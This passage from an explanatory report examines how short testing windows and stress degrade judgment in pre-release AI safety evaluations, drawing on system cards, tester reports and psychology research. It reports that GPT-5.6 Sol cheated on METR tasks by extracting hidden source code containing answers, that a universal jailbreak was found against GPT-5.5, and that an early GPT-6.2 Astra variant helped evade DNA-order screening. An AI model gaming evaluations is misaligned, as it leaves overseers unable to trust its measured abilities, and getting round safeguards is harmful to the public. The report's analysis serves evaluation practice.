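# How time pressure degrades judgment in AI safety evaluations and release decisions

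## What evaluators must judge before a release, and how long they get

A pre-release safety evaluation tests a new AI model before the developer releases it to the public. Testers check whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and whether the safeguards against such uses hold. Some testers work for the developer, and others are outsiders the developer invites. The outside testers include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among the private ones, METR measures what models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio specialises in biology.

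Evaluators usually work towards a launch date. The evaluation window, the time between their first access to a model and the date their findings are due, has ranged from three working days to about two and a half months in documented cases. Computers do much of the testing, but people choose the tests, decide when they have looked hard enough and interpret the scores. A deadline can impair any of these judgments. Most research on how deadlines do this studied people in other occupations or laboratory volunteers, so it applies to AI evaluators only to the extent that their work is similar.

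### The steps of a release decision

Companies differ in the details, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a fairly complete account of one release decision. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026.

The process starts with a danger threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, has a threshold named AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Another, CBRN-4, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No test measures either threshold directly, so staff use their judgment to pick easier tasks as stand-ins. For weapons, Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and which abilities they would need,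 partly because it could not access restricted information.

Staff then run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. They rarely have one fixed model to test. Anthropic's teams tested several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training, and some lacked the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Some checkpoints did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company counted the highest score any of them reached. A score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. On one task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) as with the standard one. A team that tried only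 the standard scaffold would have underestimated the model without being able to tell from its results.

Testers also do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not check the final configuration.

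SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another fault, found in OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026. SecureBio asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but an early variant of Astra refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a variant that refused them all. A successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but when no attack works, someone has to judge whether the safeguard is strong or the search was too short.

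Interpreting the results takes even more judgment. Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability usually aim to rule it out, meaning they judge that the model does not reach the stated threshold. Anthropic could have ruled out AI R&D-4 on tests alone if Opus 4.6 had scored below certain levels, but the model roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with the tools then available or likely to be available soon, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

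METR ran into a different problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and it considered none of these estimates robust. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

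A company's go/no-go decision is whether to release, delay, restrict or cancel a model. At Anthropic, the testing teams wrote up their findings on Opus 4.6, a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report, and both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the final decision. A company can still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and released it in September 2026 with stronger protections (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Outside testers can influence such a decision, but the company has no duty to follow their advice.

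### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluation can go wrong by passing a dangerous model (a missed danger) or by leading the company to hold back a harmless one (a false alarm).

Which error matters more depends on the loss each would cause. Suppose the evaluators think a model is dangerous with probability *p*, and that a missed danger would cause a loss of *M* and a false alarm a loss of *F*. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Holding it back has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the loss from a missed danger would be 99 times the loss from a false alarm, the company should hold the model back at any probability above 1%.

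This is why evaluators speak of ruling a danger out. Failing to find it is weaker evidence, and may fall far short when the bar is 1%. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6, repeating a warning about the previous model, that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It later released Claude Fable 5.1 on a judgment it said it held "with some uncertainty". Real decisions have no agreed figures for *M* and *F*, and the harms from the two errors come at different times. A false alarm hurts the company at once by delaying the launch and losing customers, while a missed danger may surface months later, or never, and may harm people outside the company.

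If the evidence stays the same, a stricter bar reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time to collect. In capability tests, too little time probably leads more to missed dangers than to false alarms, because testers can report only the capabilities they have managed to bring out of the model. But it can also make a model look more capable than it is, if testers fail to spot cheating. Anthropic twice lowered scores for Opus 4.6 in the month after release because an improved detection method caught cheating that the first one had missed. The corrections were tiny (83.97% became 83.73% on one web-search test), and Anthropic did not attribute the original misses to haste.

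### Time pressure, stress, workload and fatigue

Time pressure means having less time than a person needs, or believes they need, to do a task to their usual standard. Whether a three-day window creates time pressure therefore depends on how much work the question requires. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, ran a set of tests for sabotage of safety research, compared the model with two predecessors and delivered findings. Apollo Research, testing the same model, concluded that it would need substantial new experiments and gave no formal assessment.

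Acute stress is the short-term bodily and mental response to a demand that a person feels as threatening. The heart beats faster, stress hormones surge, and the mind fixes on the threat. A deadline can cause it, but plenty of people work fast and calmly. A tester with weeks left may still be badly stressed by having to tell a client that its flagship product is unsafe.

Workload is how much a person has to handle at once relative to what they can manage. A second model arriving in the same week raises it, even if neither deadline moves. Fatigue is the loss of capacity that follows long work or poor sleep. It outlasts the deadline that caused it, so a team may carry it into the next evaluation.

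All four may well occur together in a launch week, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. The difference matters for reading the research, because an experiment may impose time pressure without fear, or the reverse. It also matters for remedies, since an extra week relieves time pressure but does little for someone who already has two other models waiting. The public evidence on AI testers consists mostly of dates. Anthropic did write that its staff had fixed problems in the Opus 4.6 tests "under time pressure", which is a useful admission but doesn't measure how much pressure they were under.

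### Documented evaluation windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing windows that developers and testers have made public. An AI model did the initial research, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected, so entries that rest on this list alone deserve a little caution. The table combines the list with testing windows from Anthropic's and SecureBio's own reports.

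| Model and release date | Outside testers | Window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch; length of access not stated | miclchen, from the system card |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from the dates | miclchen, from the system card |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) | miclchen, from METR's report |
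| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen, from METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | miclchen, from both |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before launch | miclchen, from METR's report |
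| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week; access seven days before launch | miclchen, from the system card and testers |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
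| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen, from the system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | miclchen, from the system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 4 days to preliminary findings, 18 to the final report | SecureBio |

The number of days evaluators have access to a model is a poor guide to how many days of work they can do. METR's six days with o1-preview, from a Tuesday to the following Monday, included a weekend. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and another on the Monday, and a new checkpoint can force testers to repeat work they have just done. Evaluators must also deliver their findings before the launch, sometimes well before. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so setup, other tests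 and writing may have taken more than half of it. The count of days can vary even for a single piece of work, as the two figures for o3 show.

The length of the testing period can also understate how much work went into an evaluation. A tester who arrives with a finished benchmark has done months of the work in advance, and the developer's own staff may have been testing checkpoints throughout training, as Anthropic's had.

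SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings that Friday. It received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. The work took 15 weekdays from first access to final report, while the European Union's code of practice for such models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI released the model on Tuesday 17 November, leaving only one full working day between the final report and the launch. But OpenAI had learned of the most important finding, the missing refusals, in the first week, when there was still time to change the model and test it again.

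### Whether the windows have shrunk

The apparent drop from months to days in the table is less well supported than it looks. The entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover the whole period in which a company worked with outside experts, and nobody has published how long any one expert had. Most later entries cover a single organisation's work. From late 2024 onwards, the windows vary widely with no steady trend. METR had about a week with each of three models up to February 2025, then two or three weeks with each of the next three releases in the table. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days, then to three working days. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-5.5.

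Missing cases make any trend even harder to establish. miclchen included only models with a known or approximate testing duration, and many others had outside testing of unknown length. METR's description of its access to GPT-5.6 Sol covers the model versions and the setup guide but not how long the access lasted. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve of them with the developer's participation, and gives a date for each but no duration. Outsiders can't tell whether the table overstates typical testing time because companies are readier to publish long windows than short ones, or understates it because testers mention the length mainly when they want to complain about it.

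Some models also need less time than others. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" on models it had already studied, and two weeks may allow a more thorough evaluation of a model like that than of a new kind of system. Some access is also moving outside the release window. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that OpenAI made this promise in September 2026 without naming a partner or giving terms of access. Apollo has a four-month pilot project at OpenAI, although EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo complained the company had narrowed the project.

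In the best-known report of shrinking test times, the Financial Times said in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but was giving them only days with o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarised the story. People involved in the testing said it had become less thorough and had too few resources, and one current tester called the approach "reckless". They blamed competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. They also said that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, in which staff give a model extra training to bring out dangerous abilities, only on older and weaker models.

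These are insiders' accounts, and both summaries rely on the same newspaper story, so they count as one piece of evidence. They also seem to conflict with METR's two or three weeks with o3, but both can be true if different groups got different amounts of time, which the table suggests is normal. The story is good evidence that some testers felt rushed, but weaker evidence that testing time fell from six months to a few days for everyone.

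OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee separately called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then keep developing the model, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Later cases support each side a little. UK AISI confirmed that its findings from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final model. But the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested shared one underlying checkpoint, and changing only the safeguards raised refusals on its test from 2.1% to 100%.

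Automation can reduce time pressure, because testers need less time when a test runs overnight instead of over a fortnight. How much it helps depends on which part of the work was taking the time. Automation can run thousands of tasks and score them by a fixed rule. But after METR had its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, it still had to decide how to treat the cheating, and its estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on that decision.

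## Why faster decisions contain more errors

A tester deciding whether a model cheated on a test, or whether a low score means the model is weak, collects evidence until it seems strong enough to commit to an answer. A tester who has to answer sooner usually commits on less evidence. Psychologists describe this process with a simple mathematical account, the drift-diffusion model, which they use mainly for two-option choices that take about a second. It gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a person loses by hurrying, and why most of the extra errors may favor the same answer.

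### How the drift-diffusion model works

Suppose a tester has to judge whether an AI model is dangerous or safe, and keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. Each new piece of evidence moves the total up, towards "dangerous", or down, towards "safe". On average the evidence points the right way, but any single piece may mislead, so the total wanders. The tester decides that the model is dangerous if the total reaches an upper boundary at +*a*, or safe if it reaches a lower boundary at −*a*.

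The drift, *v*, is the average rate at which the total moves in the right direction. It is larger when the evidence is clearer or the tester reads it better. The noise, *s*, is the size of the total's random fluctuations. The boundary, *a*, is how much evidence the tester requires before deciding. Of the three, a deadline most plausibly changes the boundary, because a tester in a hurry settles for less evidence.

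More evidence helps because random errors partly cancel out. After a time *t*, drift has moved the total by *vt* on average, while the typical random displacement is only *s*√*t*. Quadrupling the evidence therefore quadruples the signal but only doubles the noise. When the boundaries are close together, a short run of misleading evidence can end the decision before later evidence offsets it.

For a tester who starts midway between the boundaries, the results are:

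Error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

Mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

Here exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and tanh(*x*) rises from 0 towards 1 as *x* increases from 0.

If *v* and *s* both equal 1, in arbitrary units, a tester with boundaries at 1.5 takes 1.36 units of time on average to decide and is wrong 5% of the time. If a deadline makes the same tester lower the boundaries to 0.5, the average time falls to about a sixth, 0.23 units, and the error rate rises more than fivefold, to 27%.

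The error rate also measures how much doubt remains when the tester stops. If dangerous and safe models are equally common, 27% of the models that the hurried tester calls safe are dangerous. To meet the 1% bar from the earlier example, where missing a danger was far worse than a false alarm, the tester needs boundaries at about 2.3 and an average of 2.25 units of time, almost ten times as long as the hurried tester takes. The last 0.9 units lower the error rate by only about four percentage points, but the tester can't meet the 1% bar without them.

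### When the tester already leans towards "safe"

Few testers start from zero. One may reasonably expect a model to be safe because it closely resembles another that passed a month ago. In the drift-diffusion model, such an expectation moves the starting point. If the total starts a distance *z* closer to "safe", the share of dangerous models that the tester passes is:

Missed dangers = (exp(2*vz*/*s*²) − exp(−2*va*/*s*²)) / (exp(2*va*/*s*²) − exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

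Replacing *z* with −*z* gives the false alarm rate, the share of safe models that the tester calls dangerous. The table uses a head start of 0.25, again with *v* and *s* equal to 1.

| Boundary *a* | Mean time, neutral start | Errors, neutral start | Missed dangers, start nearer "safe" | False alarms, start nearer "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.25 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 5% | 8% | 3% |
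| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% | 54% | 10% |

Moving the boundaries from 1.5 to 0.5 raises missed dangers from 8% to 54%, which is worse than a coin toss, while false alarms rise only from 3% to 10%. The tester's lean toward "safe" stays the same size, but a hurried tester requires so little evidence that the lean supplies half of what is needed to say "safe", compared with a sixth at 1.5.

A head start of 0.25 is equivalent to believing, before seeing any evidence, that the model has a 62% chance of being safe. The careful tester stops when the probability of one answer reaches 95%. The hasty tester stops at 73%, which isn't far from 62%, so prior expectations have more influence on the hasty tester's decision.

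This can be rational. If 62% of models really are safe, the hasty tester's overall error rate is still 27%, and the decisions come a little sooner than they would from a neutral start. But more of the errors are missed dangers, which is a worse outcome if those do far more harm than false alarms. A hurried tester who expected danger would instead raise too many false alarms.

These percentages depend on values chosen for the example, so they are not estimates for real evaluators. The drift-diffusion model also assumes that evidence favors the correct answer on average, which may not be true in capability testing. A tester who tried Claude Opus 4.6 only with the weaker scaffold could have run the test for weeks and become steadily more confident in an estimate that was too low. Extra time would have helped only if the tester had spent some of it on better elicitation.

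The difference in timescale is just as important, because over several days a team can sleep, argue, bring in a colleague or change the test, and the equations do not model any of this. The equations probably fit best where an evaluator makes the same kind of small judgment hundreds of times, such as deciding from a transcript whether the model cheated.

### What experiments with time limits have found

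Time limits also reduce accuracy in experiments on longer tasks, and one experiment suggests that they can do so even when people have enough time. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave French university students 18 puzzles from Raven's matrices, a reasoning test. Each puzzle is a grid of nine figures with the last one missing, and the student picks it from eight options. Gonthier randomly assigned the students to work with no limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes, and analysed results from 295 of them.

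| Time limit | Average time used | Correct answers out of 18 | Average confidence in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 minutes | 10.47 | 63% |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 9.22 | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 8.52 | 52% |

Nearly all the students without a time limit finished in about 20 minutes, so the 20-minute limit was generous. Yet students given that limit hurried from the first puzzle, spending 21 seconds on it compared with 30 in the untimed group. On average they finished with half their time left, and they scored lower than the untimed group. Unfinished puzzles can't explain the lower scores, because the 20-minute group ran out of time on only 0.2% of puzzles. Students given 10 minutes scored lower than those given 20, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

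Accuracy fell even when Gonthier compared answers that had taken equally long. Gonthier suggests that students probably lowered their threshold for answering and also worked differently, for instance by considering less information or guessing more. A lower threshold alone might explain the result, because in the basic drift-diffusion model with a neutral start, accuracy depends on where the thresholds are set, not on how long a particular decision takes.

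The students may have hurried needlessly because they couldn't know how long the later puzzles would take. AI evaluators often don't know how long an unfamiliar model will take to test, and may rush even when they have enough time. The students' confidence fell along with their scores, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did without a time limit. If the same is true of evaluators, it is worth asking them how confident they are in a hurried finding.

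Interpreting test results may be closer to finding evidence to answer a technical question. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) recruited 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses. The participants first answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, then answered them again using a search engine for medical papers, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes of searching per question. Each participant worked under all three limits, on different questions.

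After each question, participants rated whether they had had enough time. With the search engine, they got 41% of answers right when they felt short of time, 55% when they felt they had just enough and 65% when they felt they had more than enough. Without it, the figures were 31%, 35% and 36%, so searching added about 10 percentage points when they felt short of time and 29 when they felt they had more than enough. (The paper's abstract gives 6 and 32, which do not match its table.) Participants also changed more right answers to wrong ones after searching when they felt short of time.

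These three groups are defined by how rushed people felt, not by their time limits. This weakens the evidence, because a hard question can make someone both feel rushed and get the answer wrong. The researchers varied the time limits, but the published percentages don't isolate the effect of those limits.

Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023), in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, avoided that problem by comparing people with and without a time limit. They showed 665 people the benefits and side effects of six invented drugs, asked which drug they would prefer, and asked factual questions about the numbers. Some participants had between 15 and 30 seconds per question, roughly the median response time in a pilot study. As the researchers had predicted, people with a time limit chose worse drugs and knew less about them. The limit reduced factual knowledge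 more when the information was shown as grids of small icons than when it was shown as plain numbers, so the layout of a results page may affect how well a hurried reader understands it.

Not every study finds a large effect of time pressure. Burmeister, Moskaliuk and Cress (2018), in *Ubiquitous Working*, told some of their 101 students that the room was booked for another experiment and that they would need to hurry, and left an egg timer ticking nearby. Both groups actually had the same amount of time. The hurried group reported feeling more pressure but took no more or less risk in a balloon-pumping game or a choice between lotteries. In a concentration test, the groups differed only in simple addition, where the hurried students got an average of 17.17 sums right and the others 18.61. But they also attempted fewer sums, and about 92% of answers were right in both groups. The hurried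 students seem more likely to have been distracted than to have traded accuracy for speed.

The result may be weak partly because everyone had 20 seconds per page in the concentration test, so the unhurried group had a time limit too. The study also had only about 50 people in each group, so it would more often miss than detect an effect as large as the one Gonthier found between no limit and 20 minutes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any feeling of urgency damages any kind of judgment. The evidence is stronger for real time limits on difficult questions, and the hardest parts of an AI evaluation have both.

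### How nuclear engineers estimate the effect

Nuclear engineers need to estimate how often plant operators will make mistakes, including in emergencies that have never happened. In the United States they can use SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst starts with a standard probability of error, which is 0.01 for a diagnosis (a category that covers almost any mental work) or 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. The analyst then multiplies this probability by a number for each of eight influences, including available time, stress, complexity, training and the quality of written procedures.

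*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012) explains that the analyst compares the time people have with the time the task requires. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the multipliers to an older handbook, which gives error probabilities for control-room crews diagnosing a fault within various times. The table draws on both papers.

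| Level | Time available | Multiplier for diagnosis | Time in the older handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Less than the task requires | None; error is certain | 1 minute |
| Barely adequate | Exactly what the task requires | 10 | 20 minutes |
| Nominal | Slightly more than required | 1 | 30 minutes |
| Extra | More than nominal, up to twice what is required | 0.1 | 1 hour |
| Expansive | More than twice what is required | 0.01 | 1 day |

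The multiplier for stress is 1 for normal stress, 2 for high stress and 5 for extreme stress. For a diagnosis with barely adequate time and high stress, and everything else normal, the calculation is:

0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20

The crew would get the diagnosis wrong one time in five, compared with one in a hundred under normal conditions. But Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same influence twice. If the crew feels stressed only because time is short, the analyst should leave out most or all of the stress multiplier, which lowers the error rate towards one in ten. The one-in-five rate applies only if something else is also causing stress, such as a threat to the safety of the plant.

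Boring and Blackman acknowledge that much of this rests on expert judgment. Experts matched handbook entries to levels and filled the gaps where no entry was suitable. For a diagnosis under extreme stress, the handbook gives an error probability of 0.25 and SPAR-H gives 0.05. The handbook notes that data on extreme stress are scarce, partly because it is hard to study ethically.

The influences also do not necessarily multiply. For barely adequate time, extreme stress and a highly complex task, multiplying gives 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the method uses a correction formula that reduces the result to 0.72. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, draws on data including simulator runs, records from other industries and published experiments, but still relies partly on expert judgment. The NRC also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to review the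 basis for how IDHEAS-ECA combines several influences.

The starting figure of 1% describes trained operators diagnosing a fault in a plant they know, and nobody has a comparable figure for people judging a new AI model. The time multipliers come from a scale on which going from 20 to 30 minutes changes the error rate tenfold, and there's no reason to expect the same change when going from two days to three. These figures therefore don't establish that an AI evaluator with a tight deadline has a 20% chance of being wrong.

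Comparing the time available with the time required is easier to adopt, provided that testers record how long each kind of evaluation takes when they aren't rushed. To estimate an error rate for a level such as "barely adequate", they would also have to recheck hurried findings later and count how many were wrong.

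## Narrowed attention and stopping the search too early

A tester under time pressure may settle for less evidence and may also overlook other explanations for a result. Suppose a model scores low on a test of hacking skill. It may be weak at hacking, but it may also have refused some tasks, lacked a tool it needed or run into a fault in the test software. A tester who watches only the score can miss signs of these other causes, and one who assumes the model is weak won't look for them.

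The first mistake is an example of attentional narrowing, or tunnel vision, in which people under stress attend to fewer cues, usually the ones that seem central. The second is premature closure, which means settling on a conclusion before examining the available alternatives and evidence.

### Tunnel vision

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that people and animals use fewer cues as emotional arousal rises, and that they drop the peripheral ones first. This narrowing improves performance on the main task if the peripheral cues are only distractions. But if the task depends on many cues, or arousal keeps rising, people start to miss things that matter. Easterbrook ran no new experiments and offered this as a single explanation for earlier results that seemed to contradict each other. Most later psychologists attributed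 the narrowing to arousal, although Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, point out that Easterbrook attributed it to drive, or the motivation to withdraw.

*Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a literature review for NASA, describes many experiments on whether stress narrows attention. In 1954, Kohn had people study stories and comic strips under threat of electric shock. They remembered the main features but fewer details than people under little or no threat. In 1958, Callaway and Dembo asked people to judge the size of objects, either with one foot in ice water or after inhaling a drug that speeds up the heart. Both groups judged the objects to be larger than a control group did. Because people normally use shadows and neighbouring objects to judge size, Callaway and Dembo concluded that the stressed groups had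 ignored the surroundings, though this is a rather indirect way to measure attention.

Hockey's 1970 experiment came closer to a tester's situation because it had a main task and a side task. Participants kept a pointer on a moving target while watching for flashes from a row of lights, in noise of either 70 or 100 decibels. In the louder noise, they did better at tracking the target and with the central lights, but not with the lights at the edges. For an AI evaluator, the main task might be tracking the benchmark score, and the equivalent of a light at the edge might be an odd line in a transcript showing that the model had found the answer key.

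The result is less certain than its fame suggests. Forster and Grierson (1978), in *Noise and attentional selectivity*, tried and failed to reproduce it. Staal also describes a study in which noise did not impair people's ability to keep watch, and another in which a heavier workload had mixed effects on how much of the visual field people took in.

Staal lists 16 entries that support tunnel vision, but the list deliberately excludes studies with contrary results. Only three entries involve time pressure. One of them, on how people decide to leave a burning building, is the only one of the 16 labelled "real-world", but Staal describes it as a theory based on earlier research.

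The most relevant of the three is a simulation by Entin and Serfaty (1990), in which military personnel had to decide whether submarines were friendly or hostile. Under time pressure and with a second task, they sought less information and identified fewer submarines correctly. They could pay for raw readings from a probe or for the opinion of a consultant who had already interpreted the data. On hard decisions they preferred the consultant, especially as time pressure and workload grew. A rushed evaluator might similarly read a colleague's summary instead of the transcripts.

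Psychologists still disagree about what causes attention to narrow. *Myths of trauma memory* describes one alternative to Easterbrook's account, in which a shocking sight may both hold people's attention and upset them, without the emotion causing the narrowing. Others think stress fills the mind with worries, leaving less room for the task. If shocking things draw attention by themselves, a tester who finds one spectacular failure could overlook quieter ones even while calm.

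Hockey also concluded, from a later review of noise experiments, that noise tends to make people more confident without giving them better evidence. But the students in Gonthier's timed reasoning test became less confident as their scores fell. A drop in an evaluator's confidence may therefore be a better warning sign under time pressure than under other kinds of stress.

### Whether some stress improves performance

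Many textbooks draw the relationship between stress and performance as an upside-down U, with performance improving up to a moderate level of stress and then getting worse. They usually credit Yerkes and Dodson, who in 1908 used electric shocks to train mice to enter a white passage and avoid a black one. When the passages were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with moderate shocks.

Staal argues that the Yerkes-Dodson curve is no longer useful as a general law. Yerkes and Dodson never measured how stressed their mice were, and researchers who repeated the work with other animals did not get comparable results. Psychologists largely ignored the experiment for half a century, until Broadhurst revived it in 1957 with a study of rats swimming underwater. A single scale of arousal also doesn't easily explain why different stressors impair performance in different ways. Broadbent found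 that sleep loss made people slower but no less accurate, while noise made them less accurate but no slower.

Westman and Eden (1996) tested whether several kinds of mental performance decline steadily as stress rises or follow an upside-down U. They found support for the steady decline and none for the U. Other researchers have found support for the U, including a study in which people lost alertness when they had too little to do and became distracted when they had too much. It is reasonable to think a bored tester will miss things. But a manager can't use the curve to tell whether a window of three days or three weeks is nearer the top of the U, or whether there is a U at all.

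### How large the effects of acute stress are

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with a total of 2,486 participants. Researchers put some participants under acute stress, for instance by having them give a speech to evaluators or hold a hand in ice water, and compared them with participants who had not been stressed.

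The studies tested working memory, cognitive flexibility and inhibition. Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind and update it. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking. Inhibition includes ignoring distracting information and holding back a habitual action, and stress affected these two differently.

The table gives each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the stressed and unstressed averages in standard deviations. A negative number means stress made performance worse. The last column converts *g* into the average stressed person's percentile within the unstressed group, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

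| Ability | Effect of stress (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Average stressed person's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 | 42nd |
| Working memory, heavy load | −0.30 | Not given | 38th |
| Working memory, lighter load | −0.05 | Not given | 48th |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 | 38th |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 | 42nd |
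| Holding back a habitual action | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 | 62nd |

These effects are small. With a lighter memory load, the damage was too small to distinguish from chance. It was larger when people had to hold a lot in mind, as an evaluator does when comparing several checkpoints, each with different scaffolds and more than one scoring method. Shields and colleagues estimate that in a tightly controlled study with a heavy memory load, the effect would be about −0.52, which would put the average stressed person at the 30th percentile of unstressed people.

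Stress made people worse at ignoring distractions, which does not fit well with the simplest version of tunnel vision, in which stressed people drop irrelevant information. Shields and colleagues suggest that stressed people react more strongly to whatever stands out while keeping tighter control over their actions. In a launch week, what stands out may be the deadline or a client's message asking when the report will arrive.

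The working-memory result comes from 34 studies and 1,353 people, but the flexibility result comes from only six studies and 280 people. A later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found the opposite. Researchers also dispute the split between the two kinds of inhibition. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary with the same title as the meta-analysis, argued that the meta-analysis had put many of the tests in the wrong category. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternatives had little support. Experiments that threaten people with electric shocks don't settle the matter either. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* describes some in which the threat made people worse at ignoring irrelevant words, some in which it made them better, and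 some in which it had no particular effect.

The laboratory stress of a speech or a bucket of ice water differs greatly from the stress of a two-week evaluation. Laboratory stress is brief, and participants know it will soon end, while an evaluator may be under less intense stress but for much longer. The meta-analysis is a reason to expect stressed evaluators to do modestly worse on the most complicated judgments, but it can't show how often evaluators are stressed.

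### Three ways of coping with a deadline

People also adapt to time limits, sometimes sensibly. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) asked people to choose between gambles whose details stayed hidden until the person uncovered them on a computer screen. This let the researchers record what people looked at, for how long and in what order.

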